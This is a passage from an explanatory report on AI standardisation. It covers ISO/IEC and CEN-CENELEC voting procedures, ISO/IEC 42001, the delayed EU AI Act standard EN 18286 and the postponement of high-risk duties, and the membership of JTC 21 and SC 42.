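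When the comments are settled, the chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus. The chair has no vote and can't represent a country, but has considerable discretion. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, opposition counts as "sustained" only if someone has voiced it at a minuted meeting, and the committee's leadership decides case by case whose interests are concerned. The leadership must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but the Directives describe such opposition as "not akin to a right to veto". The chair can record the objection and proceed, and the objectors can appeal. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

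Organisations that don't represent a country can take part as liaison bodies if two-thirds of the P-members who vote approve. They must be non-profit and have their own process for reaching a common position. A category A liaison works with the whole committee, can nominate experts and can propose new standards. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed, and category C admits an organisation to a single working group. The committee must treat comments from liaison bodies like those from countries, but it need not count a liaison body's refusal to support a text as sustained opposition. Liaison bodies also have no vote, so a consumer group that argues for a clause in the working group depends on national bodies to defend it at the ballot.

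### Enquiry draft and final draft

Every national body can vote on the enquiry draft, so countries that aren't active in the committee can decide the result. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. Support among P-members is 70%, above the required two-thirds, but the draft fails because more than a quarter of all votes are against it. When only P-members vote, a draft therefore needs three-quarters of the votes to pass. If six other countries also vote, all in favour, the share against falls to 9 out of 36, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes.

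The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. Eight votes in favour and two against would therefore approve a draft even if twenty other countries abstained. The Directives encourage a country to abstain when it lacks national consensus or expert input.

A country that finds the draft unacceptable must vote no and give technical reasons. It can't vote yes on condition that the committee changes something. If it attaches comments to a yes vote, the committee's leadership decides what to do with them. A draft that fails can go back for further work or another ballot, become a technical specification, or be cancelled.

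A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it can send the result to a final ballot, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001, or hold a second enquiry. In the final ballot, countries can only accept the text or reject it, which would send it back to the committee. The committee sets aside any technical comments for the next revision. Little can change at this point. In the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, "in scope" in the final draft became "within the scope" in the published standard.

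### How one word changes an audit

Much of the argument over a draft concerns single words. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) summarises the controlled vocabulary that standards use: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An auditor records a "nonconformity" when an organisation has not fulfilled a requirement, but not when it has ignored a recommendation. The organisation has to correct any nonconformity.

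An invented clause reads, "The organization shall test each AI system for harmful errors before release." A recruitment company has released a tool that ranks job applicants but has never tested it. The table shows what the auditor can do under the original clause and under three amended versions.

| Wording | Can the auditor record a nonconformity? |
|---|---|
| "shall test" | Yes. The company didn't test. |
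| "should test" | No. The auditor can only remark on it. |
| "shall test, where appropriate" | Only if the company can't defend its view that testing was inappropriate here. |
| "shall consider testing" | Not if the minutes of a meeting show that the company considered it. |

A comment proposing any of these changes would take up one line on the form, and it may be made in good faith. A standard that applies to every organisation has to suit a bakery that uses AI to draft emails as well as a company that screens job applicants. "Where appropriate" is also an easy compromise between a country that wants the requirement and one that doesn't. But the phrase lets each organisation make the first judgement about whether the requirement applies to it. Countries then vote on the whole draft, so a national body that dislikes the phrase has to decide whether to vote against everything else because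 of it.

ISO/IEC 42001, reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, contains similar wording. An organisation must assess the "realistic likelihood" of its risks "where applicable", and make its AI policy available to interested parties "as appropriate". It must also "consider" the relevant controls in an annex. These are requirements, but an auditor mainly checks whether the organisation can show that it made a defensible decision in each case.

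### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard uses the "harmonized structure", a set of clause numbers, titles and core text that ISO and IEC prescribe for all management system standards. SC 42 therefore took much of the standard's text from this structure. Clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Because other management system standards share this structure, a company that already follows ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

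Most of the AI-specific material is in the planning clause and the annexes. The recruitment company would first set risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might, for instance, allow its tool to wrongly reject up to 2% of qualified applicants. The standard requires the company to have criteria but does not specify such a figure.

The company then carries out a risk assessment. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. For each risk, the company analyses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, determines the level of risk and compares it with the criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

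A separate AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. For the recruitment tool, it might cover applicants with disabilities or unusual careers, whom the tool could reject even while meeting the company's commercial goals. The company can use the results in its risk assessment.

The next task is to choose controls, the measures that reduce or otherwise modify a risk:

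1. The company decides how to treat each risk and works out which controls it needs.
2. It compares them with Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls on subjects such as data, the system's life cycle, information for users and suppliers. This is to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.
3. It adds any controls of its own that Annex A lacks and considers the guidance in Annex B on how to put controls into practice.
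4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
5. It draws up a treatment plan, and the designated managers approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

Annex A is "normative", meaning that it is part of the requirements, but an organisation need not adopt every control in it. It can leave out a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary. For example, if the recruitment company buys a finished model from a supplier, it might exclude a control on how to acquire training data. An auditor can object if an exclusion contradicts the risk assessment or if the assessment is plainly careless. But if the company underestimates a risk in good faith, the standard contains no measured limit that the auditor could use to challenge it.

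The company then has to operate the system it has designed. It repeats its assessments, monitors performance, conducts internal audits, reports to top management, and corrects nonconformities and their causes.

### What a certificate covers

Some large AI developers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate covers an organisation's management system within a stated scope. It does not certify that a model is safe, and the standard contains no test that a model must pass.

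The organisation also sets the scope, although it must consider its circumstances and what interested parties require. The "organization" in the standard can be part of a larger company, and "top management" then means whoever directs that part. A bank could certify the Dublin team that builds its fraud detector and leave out the Madrid team that runs its customer chatbot. A customer who sees the certificate has to read the scope to learn which team it covers.

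The contents list of the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), includes safety in Annex C, alongside privacy, robustness and security. But Annex C is "informative", so it contains no requirements, and it covers objectives that an organisation might have. A developer that adopts safety as an objective can choose how to measure it and what level to meet, so one that sets a demanding level and one that sets a much lower level can receive the same certificate.

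### The European vote and the Vienna Agreement

The European procedure has similar stages but weights the votes. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a draft first goes to a 12-week enquiry, which combines public comment with a vote of the national members. The technical committee deals with the comments and sends the final text to an eight-week formal vote. The formal vote can be skipped if the enquiry succeeded and the committee made no technical changes.

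In CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Each project in JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee for AI, follows the rules of whichever body leads that project.

When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, according to its *Voting policy*. One count includes all members, and the other includes only those from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). If the results differ, the Economic Area count decides. The British, Swiss and Turkish bodies can therefore help write a standard for the AI Act and vote on it, but they can't get it adopted if the Economic Area count rejects it. Large countries have more power in CEN than in ISO. Germany, France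 and the Netherlands have about 37% of the Economic Area's population, so together they could block a standard that all its other members supported.

Two agreements help the European and international bodies avoid writing the same standard twice. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, revised in 2001, CEN can leave the drafting to ISO while both organisations vote on the same text in parallel. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same for CENELEC and IEC. Companies then face one text instead of two, which Bisconti and Galisai say also helps European industry operate internationally. But it also means that countries outside Europe help decide the content of a standard that may bind Europeans. While a European standard is being developed, CEN and CENELEC members can't publish a competing national one. Once it passes, they normally have to adopt it unchanged and withdraw any national standard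 that conflicts with it.

ISO/IEC 42001 entered the European process later, as a finished text. JTC 21's remit includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. The committee submitted ISO/IEC 42001 to the European enquiry on 20 November 2025, nearly two years after publication. CEN approved it on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Sixteen weeks is too short for both an enquiry and a formal vote, so the committee presumably skipped the vote. It made no changes to the text, which members had until September 2026 to adopt nationally.

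Adoption made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard but not a harmonised one, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission had judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, so JTC 21 had to write a separate standard for that requirement. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European committees reuse international clauses where they can, but write their own precise clauses where EU law imposes duties with no international counterpart.

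## How was the first AI Act standard written, and why was it late?

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should run the quality management system the Act requires. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The Commission cited EN 18286 eighteen months after its own original deadline for the complete set of standards.

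| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards in ten areas by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts |
| June 2025 | A second request replaces the first, with a deadline of August 2025 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes to public enquiry |
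| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the duties for high-risk AI |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the postponement into law |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation takes effect |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, records both missed deadlines and the appearance of the harmonised standard that month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms that the text itself came out in July. The exact days of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and the date of the enquiry from the Longterm Wiki.

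### Why the committee missed its deadlines

The European Commission sent its first request while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, so JTC 21 started work before the law was final. When the Act was published, nine months remained until the deadline. The Commission based its second request on the final text but gave JTC 21 only until August 2025. A European enquiry alone takes 12 weeks, and no draft had yet entered one, so JTC 21 had almost no chance of meeting the new deadline.

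A blog on AI standards by adamleonsmith gives three reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the standards bodies had few resources. JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, which made consensus slow. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. This last reason fits the order in which the standards have appeared, since the first was on quality management, which committees have written standards on for decades.

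Late standards are also common elsewhere in EU law. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than ten years, according to the same blog. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. EN 18286 took just over three years from request to adoption, while the Commission had originally allowed less than two.

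When the European Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before a deadline, they still had basic problems. About a dozen officials from several Commission departments, including its research service, commented on every draft. According to the Commission, the main problems were the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had learned from other laws that a review at the very end often led to rejection, so it also registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21 to catch such problems early.

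### Why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 finished in December 2023. But *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, reports that by May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, had indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission later cited "foundational differences" between the two in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

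The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas risk in ISO/IEC 42001 can be good or bad for the organisation. Suppose a new version of the recruitment company's tool from the previous section would cut the cost of hiring by a third but wrongly reject more people whose careers were interrupted by illness. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the saving and the rejections are both effects on the company's objectives, and the company may weigh one against the other using criteria it has set itself. Under the Act, the saving isn't part of the risk, and the company has to identify the danger to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce it, and show that what remains is acceptable.

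The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the definitions, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the system's impact on individuals and society, and a conscientious company would act on it. But the standard lets the company decide how much weight to give the result, and a company that gave it little weight could still be certified. A presumption of conformity would then have obliged national authorities to treat that company as compliant with a law meant to protect the applicants, so the Commission's objection seems sound.

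Because of this decision, JTC 21 had to write a new text, and companies that sell worldwide now have two overlapping standards to follow. The committee limited the duplication by reusing many definitions from the core text that ISO and IEC prescribe for management system standards, and by adding an annex that matches the new standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### What EN 18286 requires

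The version that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines "quality" differently from ISO 9001, where it includes meeting customers' expectations. In prEN 18286, quality means that the AI system has the characteristics that the regulations require, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that discriminates unlawfully is therefore low quality under this definition, even if it satisfies every employer who buys it.

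| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Overall aim | The organisation's own AI objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Organised around | The organisation | The life cycle of each AI system |

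The recruitment company would first identify the legal requirements that apply to its tool, decide which of its systems the quality management system covers, and write a strategy for complying. Other clauses cover management's responsibilities, staff competence and resources. The longest part deals with the product's design, data management, verification (checking that the tool meets its specified requirements) and validation (checking that those requirements suit the tool's purpose).

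After the sale, the company still has to monitor the tool in use, control changes to it, manage its suppliers, and report serious incidents such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. The draft's clauses on these duties closely follow the list in Article 17 of the Act. Under the draft's definition, a complaint can come from anyone who alleges that the system has caused harm or breaks the rules, so a rejected applicant can complain, as well as a paying customer.

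prEN 18286 suggests ways to verify that safeguards against dangers to fundamental rights work. The company can consult people the tool might affect, test the tool in real conditions, or ask independent experts to review it. These suggestions are in a note to a definition and in an informative annex, so an auditor can't record a nonconformity against a company that chose none of them.

Providers also set their own "quality objectives", which the draft defines as measurable goals for meeting the legal requirements. EN 18286 is therefore a process standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but with a stricter purpose. The draft has no normative references, meaning it doesn't require compliance with any other document. A company can conform to it without using the separate standard on accuracy, even once that standard exists.

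CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard "changes everything". The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write it, was also positive. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes ANEC's contribution alongside the claim that the standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes, giving consumers stronger safeguards. An auditor can verify the processes, but whether they make recruitment tools fairer depends on the goals each company sets and what it does when it misses them.

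### How a management standard fits the Commission's checklist

The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. One criterion rules out requirements on a company's competence or resources, but the enquiry draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence".

The explanation is probably that the checklist was made for ordinary product laws. A law on toys regulates toys, so a standard that also regulated the training of toymakers would go beyond the law. But Article 17 of the AI Act regulates the provider itself, so any standard that covers it has to include requirements for the organisation. The Commission must have read the criterion loosely or set it aside, since it cited the standard anyway.

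The same tension appears in the Act's wording. According to the second request, the presumption of conformity applies to the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern AI systems. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, but the Commission still treats that article as a provision that a harmonised standard can cover.

Another criterion, that tests should be reproducible and give an objectively verifiable result, is harder to set aside. For a management standard, the test is an audit. Two auditors who visit the recruitment company separately should agree on whether it has a procedure for reporting serious incidents and whether anyone used it last year. They may well disagree on whether its staff are competent enough or its review of the training data was thorough. Audits are much less reproducible on the quality of a process than on its existence, and quality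 matters more for safety.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By October 2025 both deadlines had passed. The technical boards that supervise all CEN and CENELEC committees then adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally settle the text among themselves, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments". EN 18286 was presumably not one of the six, because it went to enquiry two weeks later.

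The package also provided for skipping the formal vote whenever the enquiry had a positive result. CEN's normal rules already allow this if the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry. The package added a guarantee that there would be no such changes, by deferring comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start on straight after publication.

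Some members of JTC 21 objected to the plan, which did weaken their position. Normally, a country that supports most of a draft but wants one "should" changed to "shall" could vote yes, submit the comment and expect the committee to deal with it before the final text. Under the shortcut, a yes vote means accepting "should" until the next version, and the country can insist on the change only by voting against the whole draft. In the meantime, a company that follows the weaker version has the presumption of conformity. Experts outside the drafting group also lost most of their say over the six drafts, and those with the least time to spare were the least likely to be "already active".

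CEN-CENELEC replied that it had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. The enquiry also remained open to every national member and to the public, which is a real safeguard because a bad draft could still fail there. If the boards had allowed another year of working group meetings, they would have protected participation but delayed standards that companies already needed.

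EN 18286 itself may have taken a longer route that included a formal vote. Its enquiry should have closed in late January 2026, and adoption came almost six months later. When JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001 through the European procedure without changes, the whole process took sixteen weeks. The longer interval suggests that the committee revised EN 18286 in response to comments, and a revised draft normally goes to a formal vote.

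The package has not yet produced the full set of standards. The European Commission says its request also covered risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The standards for all these areas were still in development on 21 October 2026, three weeks into the quarter in which CEN and CENELEC had planned to have them ready.

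### Why a committee avoids setting a number for accuracy

Some of the unfinished standards are the ones that could most easily have contained numerical limits. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it doesn't say what level is appropriate. In a 2024 brief, the JRC, the Commission's research service, described the role of standards as defining how to meet such requirements in practice. It would seem natural for JTC 21 to set the level.

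Suppose the committee proposed that every high-risk system must be at least 90% accurate. In this invented example, the recruitment tool scores 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are suitable for the job, and the company sets the score needed to reach the shortlist.

| Setting | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pass mark | 5 of 100 | 205 of 900 | 79% |
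| High pass mark | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 94% |
| Reject everyone | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |

The rule would forbid the low pass mark, which finds nearly all the suitable people, and allow a program that rejects every applicant. So the committee would need a better measure, one that treats the two kinds of error separately. It would then have to decide how bad each error is. If wrongly rejecting someone is w times as bad as shortlisting someone unsuitable, the low pass mark does less damage when:

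5w + 205 < 40w + 20

This holds when w is greater than about 5.3. An employer who pays for every interview might put w at 2, and a rejected applicant might put it at 50. Measurement can't settle who is right, because the question is how much the applicant's lost chance should count against the employer's expense. For software that looks for tumours, where the two errors are a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan, most people would choose a far higher value still. A single limit for all high-risk AI would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

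Robustness raises the same difficulty, because a system can only be robust against something in particular. A committee would have to say how much fog a pedestrian detector must cope with, or how many spelling mistakes a system that screens CVs must cope with, and how much worse the results may become.

Limits are still possible. The EU's limit on nickel in jewellery also rests on a judgement about how many allergic reactions are tolerable, but the legislature chose the number and CEN supplied only the test method. Aviation regulators likewise chose a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours before any committee wrote a software standard. In the AI Act, the legislature wrote "appropriate" and left the standards writers to decide what that meant. They are unelected volunteers from companies who must reach consensus, so they have good reason to leave the decision to the provider.

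A standard that covers every sector can still be useful without setting a numerical limit. It can require the provider to choose measures that suit the use, set the pass mark before testing, report results separately for men and women or for different age groups, and state the margin of error. Others could then repeat the test, as the Commission's checklist requires, and a customer could compare two products. But the provider would still decide what result was good enough. Numerical limits are more likely to come from standards for one sector or one use, where the errors are known and a regulator can take responsibility for weighing them.

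### How the delay changed the law

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, whether or not any standard existed. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start to a Commission decision that standards or other support were available, with the duties starting on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and Council dropped the link to a Commission decision and kept only the fixed dates. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect less than a week before the duties would have begun.

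| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards and late national arrangements for enforcing the Act had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards committee's slow progress gave the legislature a reason to suspend duties for sixteen months that it had enacted two years earlier. The legislature did at least set fixed dates for those duties, so the committee could not control when they would take effect.

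The postponement also has a lasting effect, because under the amended Act a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified that the exemption covers new copies of the same model as well as those already sold. If the recruitment company launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private buyers have no such deadline. Companies update most AI products often, so many products will soon lose the exemption. It may still encourage some companies to launch early and avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

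### Was it right to wait?

Supporters of the delay could point out that without harmonised standards, each provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or "effective" human oversight means and then convince an authority. Small firms, unlike large ones, often can't afford lawyers and consultants to do this. Authorities in different countries might have reached different answers, and some countries had not yet set up an authority. Banks, which use AI in areas such as lending, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

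However, the duties never depended on the standards, because the Act always allowed providers to show compliance by other means. Makers of radio equipment had to plan for just that. EN 18286 would have arrived only ten weeks after the original start date. The delay harms people who are wrongly refused a job or a loan in 2027, and the preamble to the new law contains no estimate of that harm to compare with the savings for companies.

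The delay also gives companies an incentive to slow down future standards, because it showed that late standards can postpone duties they dislike. A consensus procedure offers many chances to do this. The incentive isn't evidence that anyone in JTC 21 held up the work on purpose, and the novelty of the subject is enough to explain most of the delay. The argument for waiting is strong for accuracy and robustness, but the EU could have reduced the incentive by starting some other duties on time. The argument for delaying record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, for example, is weak because these duties depend much less on unsettled technical questions.

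The new law may also add to the backlog. It requires the Commission to request further standards, "without undue delay", for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product laws. The standards bodies are to base these on the AI Act standards, most of which don't exist yet.

### The option the Commission did not use

The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies miss its deadline and no harmonised standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Representatives of the member states vote on them, and anyone can read them for free in the Official Journal.

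The deadline had clearly passed by the autumn of 2025. It was debatable whether a citation could still be expected within a reasonable period, since CEN and CENELEC were promising results within about a year. The European Commission said it valued the expertise and consensus behind standards and would consider issuing guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance can help a company understand its duties but gives it no presumption of conformity. The Commission left open whether it would write common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

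The Commission had practical reasons not to write its own text. A dozen officials can review drafts, but writing standards in ten technical areas takes many more people, and most of those with the necessary experience work for companies or already sit on JTC 21. Volunteers might also have stopped contributing if they expected the Commission to replace their work. And the committee was close to finishing the quality management standard, so the Commission would have gained little by writing a rival one.

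The case for common specifications is stronger when the committee is struggling with a question of values, such as how many suitable applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly reject. The Commission knows no more about this than JTC 21 does, but it has a better claim to decide because it answers to an elected Parliament and needs the member states' support. It could set limits for a few uses where the harm is well understood and leave the test methods to JTC 21, as the EU did with nickel.

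## Who sits on the committees?

JTC 21 has more than 200 registered experts, but CEN and CENELEC don't publish their names or employers. Two attempts to count them by the interests they represent reached opposite results. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* put companies and consultancies at 55% of the members it could identify. Two months later the committee surveyed its members and found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Both results could be accurate, because they covered different people and may have classified consultants differently.

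### The count from LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people clearly described as members in other users' posts, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. This produced 143 names.

| Interest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
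| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The last row is the remainder, which presumably includes public officials and staff of national standards bodies. More than half of the 54 corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Four worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

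Euronews (2025) reported these findings as shares of "the 143 members taking part", which made a sample look like the whole committee. The group itself acknowledged that some members don't mention JTC 21 online and that it couldn't confirm everyone who did, but it saw no reason to assume a bias. That seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a role in writing the AI Act's standards and so has more reason than a civil servant to mention it online.

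Even a modest bias in the list could change whether companies and consultancies make up at least half of the committee. Suppose the committee had exactly 200 members and all 143 claims of membership were true. Companies and consultancies would then have 78 known members, and would fall short of half if they supplied fewer than 22 of the 57 people missing from the list. Twenty-two is 39% of the missing people, whereas companies and consultancies supplied 55% of those on the list.

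The European Commission, which could see the register, acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official figures to offer.

### The committee's own questionnaire

JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group, which a trade union representative chairs, launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the questionnaire covered members' countries, gender, interests, experience, time commitment, and knowledge of the AI Act and fundamental rights.

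The European Commission cited the result in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, while repeating that it held no official statistics. The reply doesn't include the number of respondents, the size of each group or a definition of "independents". The full results are on an online platform that only committee members and a few officials can open.

The response rate could explain the whole disagreement. Suppose 120 of a committee's 200 members work for companies and consultancies. If a quarter of those 120 and half of the other 80 fill in a form about inclusiveness, the task group receives 30 answers from industry and 40 from everyone else. Industry then appears to make up 43% of the committee, although it has 60% of the seats.

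The treatment of consultants could also explain it. Someone who runs a one-person consultancy might well tick "independent". If the 24 consultants on the 143-person LinkedIn list are not counted as industry, the corporate share drops to 38% and everyone else makes up 62%, so the way consultants are classified can change which group has the majority.

Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because they don't have to declare who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which advise many large companies, each had several people on the list. Some of the group's sources suggested that large corporations also pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the corporations have no office. But a consultant may equally work for small firms or a ministry, so counting all of them as industry, or none of them, is a guess.

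Small businesses raise a similar problem. ETUC listed Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small and medium-sized firms, among the civil society participants at a JTC 21 meeting. Small firms have different interests from Microsoft, but some sell AI systems that the standards will govern.

### Members who attend and members who write

Neither count measured who does the work. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, but registering takes much less effort than drafting. An anonymous officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that estimate is even roughly right, who employs those five matters more than who is on the full list. The task group's data on time commitments might show whether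 company employees contribute more hours than others, but they aren't public.

The evidence is better for some national mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote. A few publish their membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory could count members from official lists instead of LinkedIn.

| Country | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
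| United Kingdom | More than half of 89 | About a fifth | 2 of 89 |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches |

Industry had a majority in all three national committees. These committees may not be typical, since most national bodies publish nothing, but two of them are from countries among the largest in CEN. Companies probably have more weight than other groups in the committees that instruct the voters, whatever the balance among the experts who draft a text in JTC 21.

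A large company can also join several of these committees, and a count of participants by country would not show the connection. Someone from a small German firm would join the German body, DIN, while a multinational with offices in ten countries can apply in all ten. Participants in JTC 21 meetings hear only a speaker's name and country. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make much the same point, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described how employees of one company backed each other's comments from different national delegations.

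Company employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, not their employer's.

### SC 42 and the role of China

Much less information is public about SC 42, the international committee. China has one vote and can't pass or block a standard alone, so its influence depends on the people it sends and the posts they hold.

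In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Employees of Huawei, the Japanese company Fujitsu and the US chipmaker Nvidia led working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. A chair from Huawei doesn't necessarily represent China, however. Under ISO and IEC rules the secretariat nominates the chair, and the American standards body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat. Huawei's four people in JTC 21 likewise had to join through European national bodies, because China isn't a member of CEN or CENELEC. When an expert works for a multinational, their national delegation therefore reveals little about who employs them or which government, if any, backs them, and knowing the employer does little to identify that government.

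JTC 21's public list of projects named an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001.

There is no recent count of SC 42's experts by the interests they represent. A 2004 study of ISO standards in general, more than a decade before SC 42 was created, found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants, researchers less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who attended both committees told the group that large technology companies were almost the only participants at the international level. The European Commission pointed to strong participation by European experts in some international standards. Both accounts can be true, since a European expert can work for an American company.

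When the Commission chose which bodies would write the AI Act's standards, it left out ETSI, the European telecommunications body that companies can join directly. It reportedly did so because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

### Why outsiders can't check

Under the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without prior consent. The European Commission reproduced the full sentence, but Corporate Europe Observatory left out these conditions when it quoted the rule. As worded, the rule stops a participant from telling a journalist which company's employee opposed a clause, but it doesn't clearly forbid saying who the members are.

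Participants seem to read the rule broadly. One member from a non-profit organisation told the lobbying monitors that the rules were so wide that even the committee's membership was confidential. A separate rule bars participating bodies from sharing working documents with outsiders, and CEN and CENELEC don't publish minutes. The European Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons. Copyright is a weak reason to withhold a list of employers, though it may justify withholding a draft.

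The members' own platform doesn't settle the question either, because it shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. It might show that an expert comes from Ireland, for example, but not that the expert works for Microsoft. This explains how the Commission could have access to the full register in January 2025 and still tell the complainant in August that it held no document showing affiliations.

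The Commission advises anyone who wants to see the minutes to join. A person can register with a national body and ask to take part. A journalist who did so would get access but would be bound by the same confidentiality rules.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

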